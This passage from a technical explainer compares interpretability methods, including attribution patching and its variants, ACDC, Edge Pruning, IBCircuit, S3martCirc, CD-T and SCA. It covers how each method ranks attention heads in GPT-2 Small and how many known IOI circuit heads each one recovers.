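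Readers can compare two recovery scores only if both papers report the reference heads, their source and whether positions count. Both papers also need to report the candidate pool, the budget and the number of hits, so that readers can calculate the three measures and the chance level. Finally, they need to explain how the researchers turned the method's output into a ranking of heads, including whether they used signed or absolute scores, how they combined edges or neurons, and how they handled a circuit larger or smaller than the budget.

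A paper that also reports faithfulness should give the circuit size used to measure it. Seth and colleagues measured recall on 15 nodes, but measured faithfulness at a setting that kept 70% of the nodes in their Llama test. In GPT-2 Small that would be about 109 nodes, so the recall and faithfulness in one row of their table describe circuits of very different sizes. Publishing the full ranking with scores would let other researchers recalculate both at the same budget, or recalculate recall against a different list of heads.

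## How do patching and attribution methods rank heads?

Activation patching scores a head by replacing its output and rerunning the model. Attribution patching and its successors estimate that score from gradients, so the number of runs they need doesn't grow with the number of components. The estimates can be badly wrong, and researchers designed most of the newer methods to correct a particular kind of error.

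### Activation patching

Let *z* be a head's output on the clean prompt and *z′* its output on the corrupted prompt. Let *f*(*x*) be the logit difference when the model runs on the clean prompt but the head outputs *x*, and everything downstream responds to it. The head's score is

$$s = f(z) - f(z')$$

This is the noising version of the test. The experimenter averages the score over many pairs of prompts and sorts the heads.

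Each score needs its own forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output. Ranking the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small takes 146 passes per pair of prompts, one on each prompt to record the outputs and then one for each head. Scoring its 32,491 edges the same way takes 32,493 passes. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) count 2,235,025 edges in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family.

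### Attribution patching

Nanda developed attribution patching while working at the AI company Anthropic. It treats the effect of a patch as a small step along a curve and assumes that the curve is straight. The first-order Taylor expansion of *f* around the clean output is

$$f(z') \approx f(z) + (z' - z)^\top \nabla f(z)$$

and rearranging it gives an estimate of the patching score:

$$\hat{s} = (z - z')^\top \nabla f(z)$$

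The gradient ∇*f*(*z*) contains one slope for each number in the head's output, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes as that number changes. A head in GPT-2 Small adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream at each token position. The formula multiplies the change in each number by its slope and adds up the products.

Three passes supply everything the formula needs, for every component at once:

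1. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every component's *z*.
2. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every component's *z′*.
3. A backward pass from the clean logit difference gives every component's gradient. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output towards the input, so it has to compute the gradients at later components to reach the earlier ones.

The remaining steps are multiplication and addition. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda estimates that the approximation would be about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for scoring every head of GPT-2 XL separately at each position of a 100-token prompt. For the 144 whole heads of GPT-2 Small, it is only about 36 times faster, and exact patching already takes little compute, so a recovery test at that scale doesn't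 need the approximation. Researchers use it there mainly to learn whether they can trust it on edges, neurons and larger models, where exact patching is too slow.

Nanda compared the two scores on IOI and found that attribution approximated patching well for the outputs of individual heads, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Part of the reason is layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each component. Rescaling removes any change in the vector's length, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. A single head's output is usually a small part of the stream and points in a largely unrelated direction, so this affects its estimate little. Replacing the whole stream is too large a change for a linear estimate.

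### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges and named the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Because a node's input is a sum, corrupting the edge from *u* to *v* changes *v*'s input by exactly the change in *u*'s output, and the same Taylor step gives

$$\hat{s}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \nabla_v f$$

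Here ∇<sub>*v*</sub> *f* is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input of *v*. It includes only effects that pass through *v*, as though *v* had its own copy of the residual stream.

Two forward passes and one backward pass are still enough to score every edge. GPT-2 Small has 157 nodes that send output (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 inputs that receive it (three per head, one per MLP and the final output). The passes give one difference per node and one gradient per input, and all 32,491 edge scores are calculated from these. Syed and colleagues then sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top *k*.

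Edge scores are closely related to head scores. By the chain rule, the gradient at a head's output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs that read it, so

$$\sum_v \hat{s}(u \to v) = \hat{s}(u)$$

The sum of a head's signed outgoing edge scores is thus its attribution patching score, but the sum of their absolute values is not, because positive and negative scores no longer cancel. The two sums can therefore rank heads differently even when they come from the same three passes.

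EAP would score every edge at zero if it used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure that Conmy and colleagues recommended for scoring patches. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero in the unpatched model and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum there and every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using task-specific measures, such as the logit difference.

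### When the curve is not straight

The gradient can also be close to zero with the logit difference. Suppose a name mover divides its attention between "Mary" and "John". If *a* is how much better its query matches "Mary" than "John", the weight on "Mary" is

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

which is nearly flat when *a* is far from zero and steep in between. Suppose also that an earlier head sets *a*, and that the logit difference is 4σ(*a*). On the clean prompt *a* is 6, so the weight is 0.998 and the logit difference is 3.99. On the corrupted prompt *a* is −6 and the logit difference is 0.01. Activation patching gives the earlier head a score of 3.98, almost the whole behaviour.

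Attribution patching uses only the slope at *a* = 6, which is 4σ(6)(1 − σ(6)), or 0.0099. It multiplies this slope by the change in *a*, which is 12, to get an estimate of 0.12. That is 3% of the true effect, so the head could easily drop out of the top *K*. The function is saturated at *a* = 6, meaning a small change in its input barely alters its output. Taking the gradient on the corrupted prompt wouldn't help, because the curve is equally flat at −6.

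The same curve can also make the estimate too large. If *a* is 0 on the clean prompt and −6 on the corrupted one, the slope at the starting point is 1 and the estimate is 6, although the true effect is only 1.99. Syed and colleagues observed such overestimates in the small docstring model. For the edges with outlying scores, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and found that the effect levelled off. Across all edges, the estimates were on average about twice the true effects, and the two were only weakly related (*R*² = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect linear fit).

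Nanda considers underestimates more serious than overestimates, because an experimenter can check the highest-scoring components with activation patching and discard any that were overrated. This only works if the check comes before the list is cut to *K* heads; otherwise, an overrated head takes the place of one that belongs there. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared attribution patching with other fast approximations and found it clearly the best, but also found two kinds of failure that make it miss important components. The paper proposed a change to address each, and a way to bound the probability that important components are still missed.

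### EAP-IG: averaging along a path

Calculus offers a way around saturation. The exact difference between two values of a function is its slope accumulated over the whole distance between them:

$$f(z) - f(z') = (z - z')^\top \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(z' + \alpha (z - z')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Averaging the gradient over *m* points on the straight line from *z′* to *z* approximates the integral. This technique, called integrated gradients, was already in use for measuring how much each part of a network's input contributes to its output. Applied to the name mover example, with equally spaced points ending at the clean value, it gives:

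| Steps (*m*) | Values of *a* at which the slope is taken | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0, 6 | 6.06 |
| 3 | −2, 2, 6 | 3.40 |
| 5 | −3.6, −1.2, 1.2, 3.6, 6 | 3.94 |
| True effect | | 3.98 |

Using one step is the same as ordinary attribution patching. Using two steps overestimates the effect because one of them lands on the steepest part of the curve and gets half the weight in the average. Using five steps recovers 99% of the effect.

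Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP to make EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). With *e* and *e′* as the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, an edge's score is

$$\hat{s}_{IG}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v f\Big(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

where *f* now takes the blended embeddings as its input. The model runs *m* times on a blend of the two prompts, and each run has its own backward pass. Hanna and colleagues use *m* = 5, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, because the model's output on a blended prompt differs from its output on the clean one, so the gradient is no longer zero.

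The example moves one component's value and holds the rest of the input fixed, as activation patching does. The path in this formula instead moves the embeddings, so every activation in the model shifts together. EAP-IG can therefore score every edge with the same *m* runs, but the averaged gradient for a given head need not equal that head's patching effect, however many steps are used. A variant by Marks and colleagues moves the node outputs. It needs separate runs for each group of components that the model computes in parallel, so the number of runs grows with the model's depth. Hanna and colleagues found that the variant's circuits were about as faithful as those of EAP-IG.

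Their measurements fit this account. EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and EAP agreed better with activation patching over the full ranking of edges. But EAP-IG's scores had a higher linear correlation with the true scores, above 0.8 on all six tasks, and it generally agreed better on the top 50 or so edges. A small budget depends on the top of the ranking, so EAP-IG's worse agreement further down may not matter.

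Three integration steps gave circuits about as faithful as 50 did, a smaller difference than expected from the theory of integration. A simpler baseline, which averages only the gradients on the clean and the fully corrupted prompt, was worse than EAP-IG on only one of the six tasks. In the name mover example that baseline would still give 0.12, because both ends of the curve are flat. Saturation at both ends was therefore probably not the main problem on the other five tasks, and adding a second gradient from a different point may account for most of the improvement.

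The exception was subject–verb agreement, in which the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which the task needs, while EAP-IG gave it a high score. Many of the heads EAP selected were left with no incoming edges, and the clean-up step that deletes such heads emptied EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

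Hanna and colleagues also changed how edges are chosen. Their search starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. A head can enter only if it has a route to the output, so the search leaves out a high-scoring edge between two heads with no such route. The resulting circuit may therefore contain different heads than the top of a ranking by edge scores alone.

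### EAP-GP: a path that follows the model

Zhang, Dong and colleagues object that a straight path wastes steps. For an edge they examined on IOI, the gradient stayed close to zero over the first and last fifth of the path, so EAP-IG's steps there contributed almost nothing. Their method, EAP-GP (edge attribution patching with GradPath), picks each point using the model's own gradients. It begins at the clean activation, γ<sub>0</sub> = *z*<sub>*u*</sub>, and takes steps that bring the model's output closer to its output under the corrupted activation:

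$$g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j} \big\| G(\gamma_j) - G(z'_u) \big\|^2, \qquad \gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}$$

*G*(γ) is the model's output when the activation is γ. Dividing by the length of *g*<sub>*j*</sub> makes every step one unit long. The score then has the same form as before, with the gradient averaged over the new points:

$$\hat{s}_{GP}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_v f(\gamma_j)$$

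Zhang, Dong and colleagues use *k* = 5. On IOI, with 2.5% of the edges kept, their circuits reached 80.1% faithfulness, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. On Greater-Than, all three methods scored above 96%.

The gain is better supported than the explanation for it. A flat stretch doesn't in itself cause an error, since the output really doesn't change there, and in the name mover example five straight steps were enough despite two flat ends. The update rule also doesn't guarantee that the path reaches the corrupted activation. In the example, five unit steps from *a* = 6 reach only *a* = 1, and the estimate is 3.56, slightly worse than the straight path's 3.94. This is a hard case for a method meant for activations with hundreds of dimensions, because a path in one dimension can't go around a flat region. But more steps didn't reliably help in the real tests either. Zhang,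 Dong and colleagues report that faithfulness sometimes fell when *k* exceeded 5, and suggest that the path becomes unstable near the corrupted activation.

EAP-GP is also the slowest of the three. On IOI, EAP took 12.6 seconds, EAP-IG 49.7 and EAP-GP 232.5, nearly five times as long as EAP-IG. Seth and colleagues estimate that EAP-GP needs only about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps. This matches the number of passes, since each step needs one extra forward and backward pass to find the next point. The rest of the measured gap may come from the implementation.

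### RelP: changing the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep a single point and replace the gradient instead. Relevance patching (RelP) scores a component by

$$\hat{s}_{RelP} = (z - z')^\top \rho$$

where ρ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its components by working backwards through the layers. In practice, the backward pass treats some non-linear factors as constants. One is the factor by which layer normalization divides, which Nanda had already suggested fixing. Others are the attention weights and the factor in an MLP's activation function that determines how much of the input passes through. The cost remains two forward passes and one backward pass.

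For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on IOI, RelP raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956. Its gains were largest on MLP outputs and the residual stream, so this figure is a poor guide to how much it improves a ranking of heads. Ordinary attribution patching already ranks heads fairly well, and RelP could even make the ranking worse because it treats attention weights as constants. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by changing where the name movers attend, and a backward pass with fixed attention weights leaves out that effect. In the name mover example, RelP would give the earlier head a score of zero.

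*When Attribution Patching Lies* corrects the estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for the curve's bend at the starting point.

### Separate scores, and one kind of corruption

All these methods score components separately and then sort them, so the top *K* heads may not be the *K* heads that matter most as a group. If two heads can replace each other, both may score near zero, whether the patching is exact or approximate. Testing groups of heads would expose such cases, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three.

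The scores also depend on the corrupted prompt, because every formula gives exactly zero if a component's clean and corrupted outputs are the same. The usual IOI pairs change only the second mention of the subject. The model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so every activation before the changed word is identical in both prompts.

This affects the two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. They act at the word after the subject's first mention, well before the change, so none of these methods can detect their effect there with such a pair. Nanda notes that this corruption does not reveal previous-token heads. Either head may still get a small score for what it does after the changed word, and a test that counts whole heads would count it as a hit. Replacing all the names, as Wang and colleagues did for path patching, also changes the earlier activations, so the methods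 can measure what the heads contribute there.

Changing more of the prompt makes denoising more likely to miss parts of the circuit. A name mover needs a query that encodes which name to avoid and keys that mark where the names are. If the corrupted prompt is unrelated text, restoring the query alone has no effect, because there are no matching names to attend to. Nanda therefore prefers prompts that differ in one relevant detail, and suggests several kinds of prompt pair for finding different parts of a circuit. An experimenter who follows this advice gets several rankings of the same heads and has to decide how to combine them before applying a single budget.

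## How do search, mask-learning and other methods select heads?

Patching and attribution measure what one head or edge does while the rest of the model is intact. ACDC, Edge Pruning and related methods instead search for a small set of components that together reproduce the behaviour. Whether such a method keeps a head depends on which other components it keeps, and the experimenter can often control the set's size only indirectly.

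### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to follow the manual routine of working backwards from the output. Let *G* be the full model and *H* the subgraph that remains at a given moment, with every removed edge carrying its activation from the corrupted prompt. The experimenter chooses a threshold τ, and the search runs as follows:

1. Set *H* to the full graph and sort its nodes from output to input.
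2. At the first node, take one incoming edge and remove it temporarily.
3. Run the model and measure the KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and those of the reduced graph.
4. If the removal increased the divergence by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

With *H* \ *e* as the subgraph without edge *e*, the condition in step 4 is

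$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

KL divergence works here, although it gives EAP a gradient of zero, because ACDC measures the actual change in the output.

Consider a model with an input I, two heads A and B, and an output O. It has five edges: I→A, I→B, A→O, B→O and a direct edge I→O that does nothing for the task. Either head can supply the name "Mary" almost as well as both together. The full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90 and "John" 0.10. With one head's signal corrupted, "Mary" gets 0.88, and with both corrupted it gets 0.50. If τ is 0.01 and the search tests B before A, it goes like this:

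| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B→O | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | remove |
| A→O | 0.002 | 0.368 | 0.366 | keep |
| I→O | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 | remove |
| I→B | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 | remove |
| I→A | 0.002 | 0.368 | 0.366 | keep |

Suppose heads A and B both supply the same name to the output O, and ACDC tests the edge B→O first. Removing that edge barely changes the output because A still supplies the name. A→O is then essential, so ACDC keeps it and returns the path through A. It would have returned the path through B if it had tested A→O first. Activation patching of the intact model would give both heads the same tiny score, so it could easily miss both, whereas ACDC finds one. If both heads are on the reference list, ACDC's recall in this example is 0.5.

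Conmy and colleagues test later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. They report that the order affected the results on one task.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. A search that removes 1,000 edges, each raising the divergence by just under 0.001, can end with a divergence of almost 1. ACDC also never restores an edge it has removed. Suppose A needs ten incoming edges to do what B does with one. ACDC tests the edges into the output before it tests any edges into A or B, so it may drop B and keep the larger path through A.

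The choice of measure also affects which components the search keeps. A subgraph can have a larger logit difference than the full model, because the search may have removed components that work against the right answer. In one run of an early version that maximized the logit difference, Conmy and colleagues saw it range from 1.5 to 5.0. They also tried making the search match the full model's logit difference, but whenever the subgraph was above that value, the search discarded components it would otherwise have kept. Partly because of these problems, they recommend KL divergence.

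### Fitting ACDC's circuit to a head budget

ACDC's threshold gives only coarse control over the circuit's size. In the example, no threshold returns exactly three edges. A τ of 0.001 keeps four edges and both heads, any τ from about 0.002 to 0.366 keeps two edges and one head, and a higher τ removes every edge.

To get *K* heads, an experimenter first has to decide when a head belongs to the circuit, for example when at least one edge into it and one edge out of it survive. The experimenter then has to rank the heads, since the surviving edges come unranked. One option is to run the search at many thresholds and rank each head by the highest threshold at which it survives. But the circuits may not shrink in an orderly way as the threshold rises. When Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold, ACDC sometimes returned a circuit that was no better than another of its circuits, either at including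 the known edges or at excluding the rest.

Running one search and ranking edges by the increase in divergence that ACDC measured for each would take less compute, but the ranking would mostly reflect which head the search tested first, because the increases come from different subgraphs. In the example, B→O gets 0.002 and A→O gets 0.366, although the two heads are interchangeable.

A third option is to rescore the surviving heads with activation patching and keep the top *K*. This gives a usable ranking, but the test then measures a combination of ACDC and patching. This option also needs a rule for filling the empty slots when fewer than *K* heads survive.

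### Edge Pruning: training all the switches together

Mask learning gives each component a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no decision, and adjusts all the numbers together by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with an early method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, which they adapted to circuit discovery. Subnetwork Probing learns one mask value per node and rounds the values to 0 or 1 at the end. A coefficient sets how strongly the loss penalises large circuits, so the experimenter again has to try many coefficients to get circuits of different sizes.

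Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the masks on edges instead. They combine clean and corrupted signals as in the faithfulness formula, except that each switch can take any value between off and on. A mask of 0.7 passes on 70% of the clean signal and 30% of the corrupted one. The output changes smoothly with the mask, so the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust it.

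With edge pruning, each node receives its own mixture of signals, so the model can't keep one running sum for all of them. Bhaskar and colleagues store every earlier node's output separately and compute a new sum for each node, which takes more memory than pruning whole nodes.

A mask that ends training at 0.5 would not say whether the edge belongs to the circuit. To push the masks towards 0 and 1, Edge Pruning draws them from a distribution called the hard concrete. It combines a learned number for each edge with random noise, squeezes the result into a value *s* between 0 and 1, and then stretches and clips it to give the mask *m*:

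$$m = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

Any *s* below about 0.08 becomes exactly 0, and any above about 0.92 becomes exactly 1. The noise also lets training reduce the number of open edges. This count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, but the probability that an edge is open changes smoothly with the learned number, so training can lower that probability instead.

The loss combines faithfulness with a target for the share of edges removed:

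$$L = D_{KL}(G \,\|\, C) + \lambda_1 (t - s_C) + \lambda_2 (t - s_C)^2$$

Here *C* is the masked model, *s*<sub>*C*</sub> is the share of edges it currently removes, and *t* is the target share, which rises from 0 during training. Training also adjusts λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> to increase the penalty, so the pressure to remove edges grows for as long as the circuit is too large. After training, a cutoff such as 0.5 turns the masks into a definite set of edges.

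The target controls the size only approximately. Bhaskar and colleagues found that runs usually settle slightly below it, and they advise setting *t* above 1, which no circuit can reach, to push the masks towards smaller circuits. The target also counts edges, and the same number of edges can connect few heads or many. Bhaskar and colleagues added a second mask for each node, which closes all its outgoing edges at once, because it was hard to reach small sizes with edge masks alone. But the target doesn't apply to the node masks. For a fixed head budget, putting the target on nodes would be more direct, and Zheng and colleagues ran a node-level version of the method as a baseline.

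Training all the masks together avoids ACDC's dependence on the order of tests, but it can still remove redundant heads. In the two-head example, suppose the loss is the KL divergence plus 0.01 for every edge kept. Keeping both heads takes four edges and gives a loss of 0.040. Keeping one takes two edges and gives 0.022, while keeping neither gives 0.368. The loss is therefore lowest with one head, and it is the same for either. If A needed ten incoming edges, keeping only B would give a lower loss than keeping only A, whereas a greedy search that tested B first would remove B and keep A. Gradient descent may still settle on A, since it isn't guaranteed to find the lowest loss.

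Trained masks can also overfit their training examples. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore used separate IOI prompts for training (200), validation (200) and testing (36,084). The masks may also produce a behaviour that the model did not have. Conmy and colleagues ran their methods on a "reset" network as a control, and Subnetwork Probing could still improve its score there, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. They took this as a sign that the method is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

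### IBCircuit and S3martCirc: other losses for the mask

IBCircuit also learns a soft mask over components, but uses an information bottleneck. The idea is to let through as little information as possible while keeping what the task needs. Seth and colleagues give its loss as

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + \beta L_{IB}$$

The first term rewards the masked model for doing the task, and the second pushes the mask towards a small circuit. According to the IBCircuit paper, the loss depends only on how the model behaves on clean prompts, so the method needs no corrupted ones. The ratio of α to β influences the circuit's size but does not set it exactly. Every component ends with a score, so the experimenter can take the *K* components with the highest scores.

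Ranking heads by their trained mask values requires some caution. The loss rewards a good set of components but does not require the most important head to have the highest value. Two heads with mask values of 0.97 and 0.94 may both be essential, and the gap between them may depend on the random start. If the budget is much smaller than the trained circuit, the top *K* heads are only part of that circuit, and training did not check whether they work without the rest.

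Zheng and colleagues designed S3martCirc to learn both whether a component matters and what it does. Its nodes are attention heads and individual MLP neurons, about 37,000 in GPT-2 Small. Each node has three coefficients that should add up to 1: one for being unimportant (*c*<sub>*u*</sub>), one for passing information along (*c*<sub>*p*</sub>) and one for transforming it (*c*<sub>*f*</sub>). A node becomes a candidate for the circuit if *c*<sub>*p*</sub> + *c*<sub>*f*</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>*u*</sub>. Ranking nodes by that sum would be the natural way to apply a budget.

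Training begins with a discovery loss, which combines the KL divergence from the full model with a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. After this warm-up, it alternates with a second loss that assigns roles. To measure how much a node transforms its input *X* into its output *Y*, Zheng and colleagues compare the similarities between all pairs of tokens before and after the node:

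$$FI = \frac{\|\text{Sim}(X) - \text{Sim}(Y)\|_F}{\|\text{Sim}(X)\|_F}$$

Sim is the table of pairwise similarities, and the double bars measure the overall size of a table. For each candidate, the second loss adds

$$-c_f \cdot FI - \frac{c_p}{FI}$$

so a node with a large *FI* gains more from the transforming role and a node with a small *FI* gains more from the passing role. The two roles are equally attractive at *FI* = 1. A third loss, used in both stages, favours coefficients near 0 or 1, makes the three add up to 1 and penalizes every node that stays in the circuit.

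Zheng and colleagues argue that knowing a component's role helps to identify it as important. The formula gives some reason to doubt this, because a candidate with an *FI* of 0.01 gets a reward of up to 100 for the passing role, however little it does for the task, and that reward counts against removing it. The roles are also debatable, as Zheng and colleagues class name movers as transforming nodes, while the original IOI study describes these heads as copying a name to the output.

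### CD-T: following one part of an activation

Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) requires no gradients and no training. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, split a head's output into a relevant part, whose influence they want to follow, and an irrelevant remainder:

$$x = x_{\text{rel}} + x_{\text{irr}}$$

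CD-T then carries the relevant and irrelevant parts forward through the model, using a rule for each operation. It multiplies each part by a weight matrix separately and divides any added constant between them in proportion to their sizes. Attention is harder to split because it multiplies queries by keys, and each contains both parts. Suppose a query is 2 + 1 and a key is 1 + 3, with the relevant part first. The full product is 3 × 4 = 12. CD-T counts only 2 × 1 = 2 as relevant and assigns the other 10 to the irrelevant part, including the 6 that comes from multiplying the relevant part of the query by the irrelevant part of the key.

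Hsu and colleagues describe these equations as free of approximation. The two parts do add up to the true activation at every step, but the treatment of mixed products is a convention, so the relevant part may not equal the head's causal effect. This convention could make it harder to find heads that act through another head's query, as the S-inhibition heads do, because the matching keys come largely from elsewhere. Hsu and colleagues still found three of the four S-inhibition heads when they traced back from the name movers.

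The search starts with the output as its target and works backwards:

1. For every head upstream of the target, split the output and carry the two parts forward to the target.
2. Score the head by how large the relevant part is on arrival.
3. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit, for example the top 5%.
4. Remove heads that the circuit does better without.
5. Make the newly selected heads the next targets, and stop when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or no longer improves.

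When the targets are other heads, the score of source *s* for a set of targets *T* is

$$R(s, T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\|t_{\text{rel}}\|_1}{\|t_{\text{irr}}\|_1}$$

where the bars denote the sum of absolute values. The score has no sign, so the method can select heads that work against the right answer. Step 4 could then remove them again, although Hsu and colleagues say that pruning was sometimes unnecessary.

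CD-T needs no matched pairs of prompts, and Seth and colleagues classify it as a method that uses only clean data. But the user still has to choose which part of a head's output counts as relevant. For IOI, Hsu and colleagues use the head's deviation from its average output over sentences with three random names, the same corrupted data that the original study used for ablation. Without a suitable reference set, it isn't obvious how to start separating relevant from irrelevant output.

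Filling a fixed budget requires ranking heads whose scores may not be on the same scale. The first round scores heads by their effect on the answer, and later rounds score them by their effect on other heads, so a score of 0.2 can mean different things in different rounds. Scores also vary with the number of layers a head's effect passes through. Hsu and colleagues divide each score by the average for its layer, which makes layers more comparable but also gives a head in an unimportant layer a better chance of a high rank. Taking the top *K* from the first round alone avoids mixing rounds but omits the backward search.

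### SCA: what paraphrases have in common

Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), the method that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose in *Beyond Patching*, replaces the corrupted prompt with paraphrases. Its premise is that rewording a prompt changes the surface but not the computation the task requires, so whatever the gradients have in common should point to the circuit. These are gradients of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, whereas attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations. SCA proceeds in three stages:

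1. For each example, average the gradient over its paraphrases. This reduces the part that depends on wording.
2. Group the weights by layer and by type (attention or MLP), and apply singular value decomposition to each group's gradients. This finds the main directions along which they vary. Keep the leading directions that account for 95% of the variation.
3. Score each unit in group *B* by

$$I(u) = \text{cons}(B) \cdot \text{share}(u)$$

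The first factor measures how closely the group's gradients align across examples. It is the length of their average after scaling each gradient to length 1. Two gradients that point the same way give 1, two at right angles give 0.71, and two in opposite directions give 0. The second factor measures how much of the leading directions lies in the unit's own weights, divided by the number of those weights so that large units don't score higher just because of their size.

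This ranks every head, so a budget of *K* takes the first *K*. The ranking is least reliable between layers, because neither factor depends on the overall size of a group's gradients. Multiplying every gradient in one layer by 100 would leave its heads' scores unchanged, so heads in a layer that barely affects the task could rank high if the layer's small gradients agree.

SCA also defines a head by its value and output weights, leaving out its query and key weights. The score therefore reflects what information the head moves more directly than what determines where it attends. SCA doesn't remove or replace anything while ranking, so an intervention is still needed to test whether a high-scoring head matters as predicted.

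### What the methods need and what they cost

| Method | Basis for selection | Interactions between components | Data | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | rise in KL divergence when an edge is removed | with edges removed earlier | clean and corrupted pairs | one run per edge |
| Edge Pruning | KL divergence and target size | yes, during training | clean and corrupted pairs | mask training, with extra memory |
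| IBCircuit | task performance and information penalty | yes, during training | clean prompts | mask training, 1,000 passes through the data by default in *CircuitKIT* |
| S3martCirc | KL divergence, right answer, role and size | yes, during training | prompts with right answers | mask training in two alternating stages |
| CD-T | size of the relevant part at a target | partly, when pruning | prompts and a reference set for averages | about one run per head in each round |
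| SCA | gradient directions shared across examples | shared directions within a layer, without a removal test | paraphrases | one backward pass per paraphrase, then a decomposition per group |

Seth and colleagues timed four of these families on IOI in GPT-2 Small, including the time for two faithfulness checks. CD-T took 25 seconds, IBCircuit 63 and the three EAP methods between 66 and 140, while ACDC took 3,322, or about 55 minutes. The methods rank differently in the time and memory they need on larger models. IBCircuit trains on all its data in a single batch, so its memory use grows with the model, which is partly why Seth and colleagues limited their six-method comparison to GPT-2 Small. CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges, so running the model once for each edge is impractical. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks on it by spreading the work over several GPUs, and found circuits with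 about 0.04% of the edges, or roughly 1,500.

Methods that consider interactions have an advantage when heads work only in combination, because removing one head then shows how much the others depend on it. When heads are redundant, favoring a small circuit becomes a disadvantage. A method can satisfy its loss or threshold by keeping only one of two interchangeable heads, but it loses recall if the reference list contains both. Rankings such as SCA's do not favor small circuits and can return both heads if each scores highly enough by itself.

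## How many known heads does each method recover?

In published tests on the IOI task, the best methods found 60% to 100% of the known heads their budget allowed. But a method's rank can change a lot between studies. For example, ACDC returned only known heads in one experiment, but found just two known heads in another.

### Early results

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI and got a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Its precision was 1 and its recall was 9/26, or 0.35. Nine heads drawn at random from GPT-2 Small would all be among the 26 about once in 18 million draws. The threshold, not a budget, determined the number of heads, so the low recall is weak evidence about how many ACDC could find with a looser threshold. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand,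 and these edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP over a range of settings and compared the areas under their ROC curves. ACDC had the largest area on IOI and Greater-Than, but it wasn't reliable. All the methods were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. The best measure also varied by task. On IOI, ACDC did worse with the logit difference than with KL divergence, while on the docstring task it did well with that task's own measure.

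Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues reported that EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC, based on the same kind of area under the curve, averaged over several tasks. These comparisons mainly counted edges and covered circuits of every size, so they don't show how many known heads a method would find if it could pick only, say, 15 heads.

### Six methods with 15 slots each

In 2026, Seth and colleagues tested how many known heads six methods from their CircuitKIT library recover. Each method ranked the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 Small using 256 IOI examples, and they counted how many of the 15 known heads appeared in its top 15. They measured faithfulness on another 256 examples, using a scale where 0 is the corrupted baseline and 1 is the full model.

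| Method | Known heads found | Recall | Faithfulness (patching) | Faithfulness (ablation) | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 10 of 15 | 0.667 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 140 |
| EAP | 9 of 15 | 0.600 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 9 of 15 | 0.600 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 87 |
| IBCircuit | 5 of 15 | 0.333 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 63 |
| ACDC | 2 of 15 | 0.133 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 3,322 |
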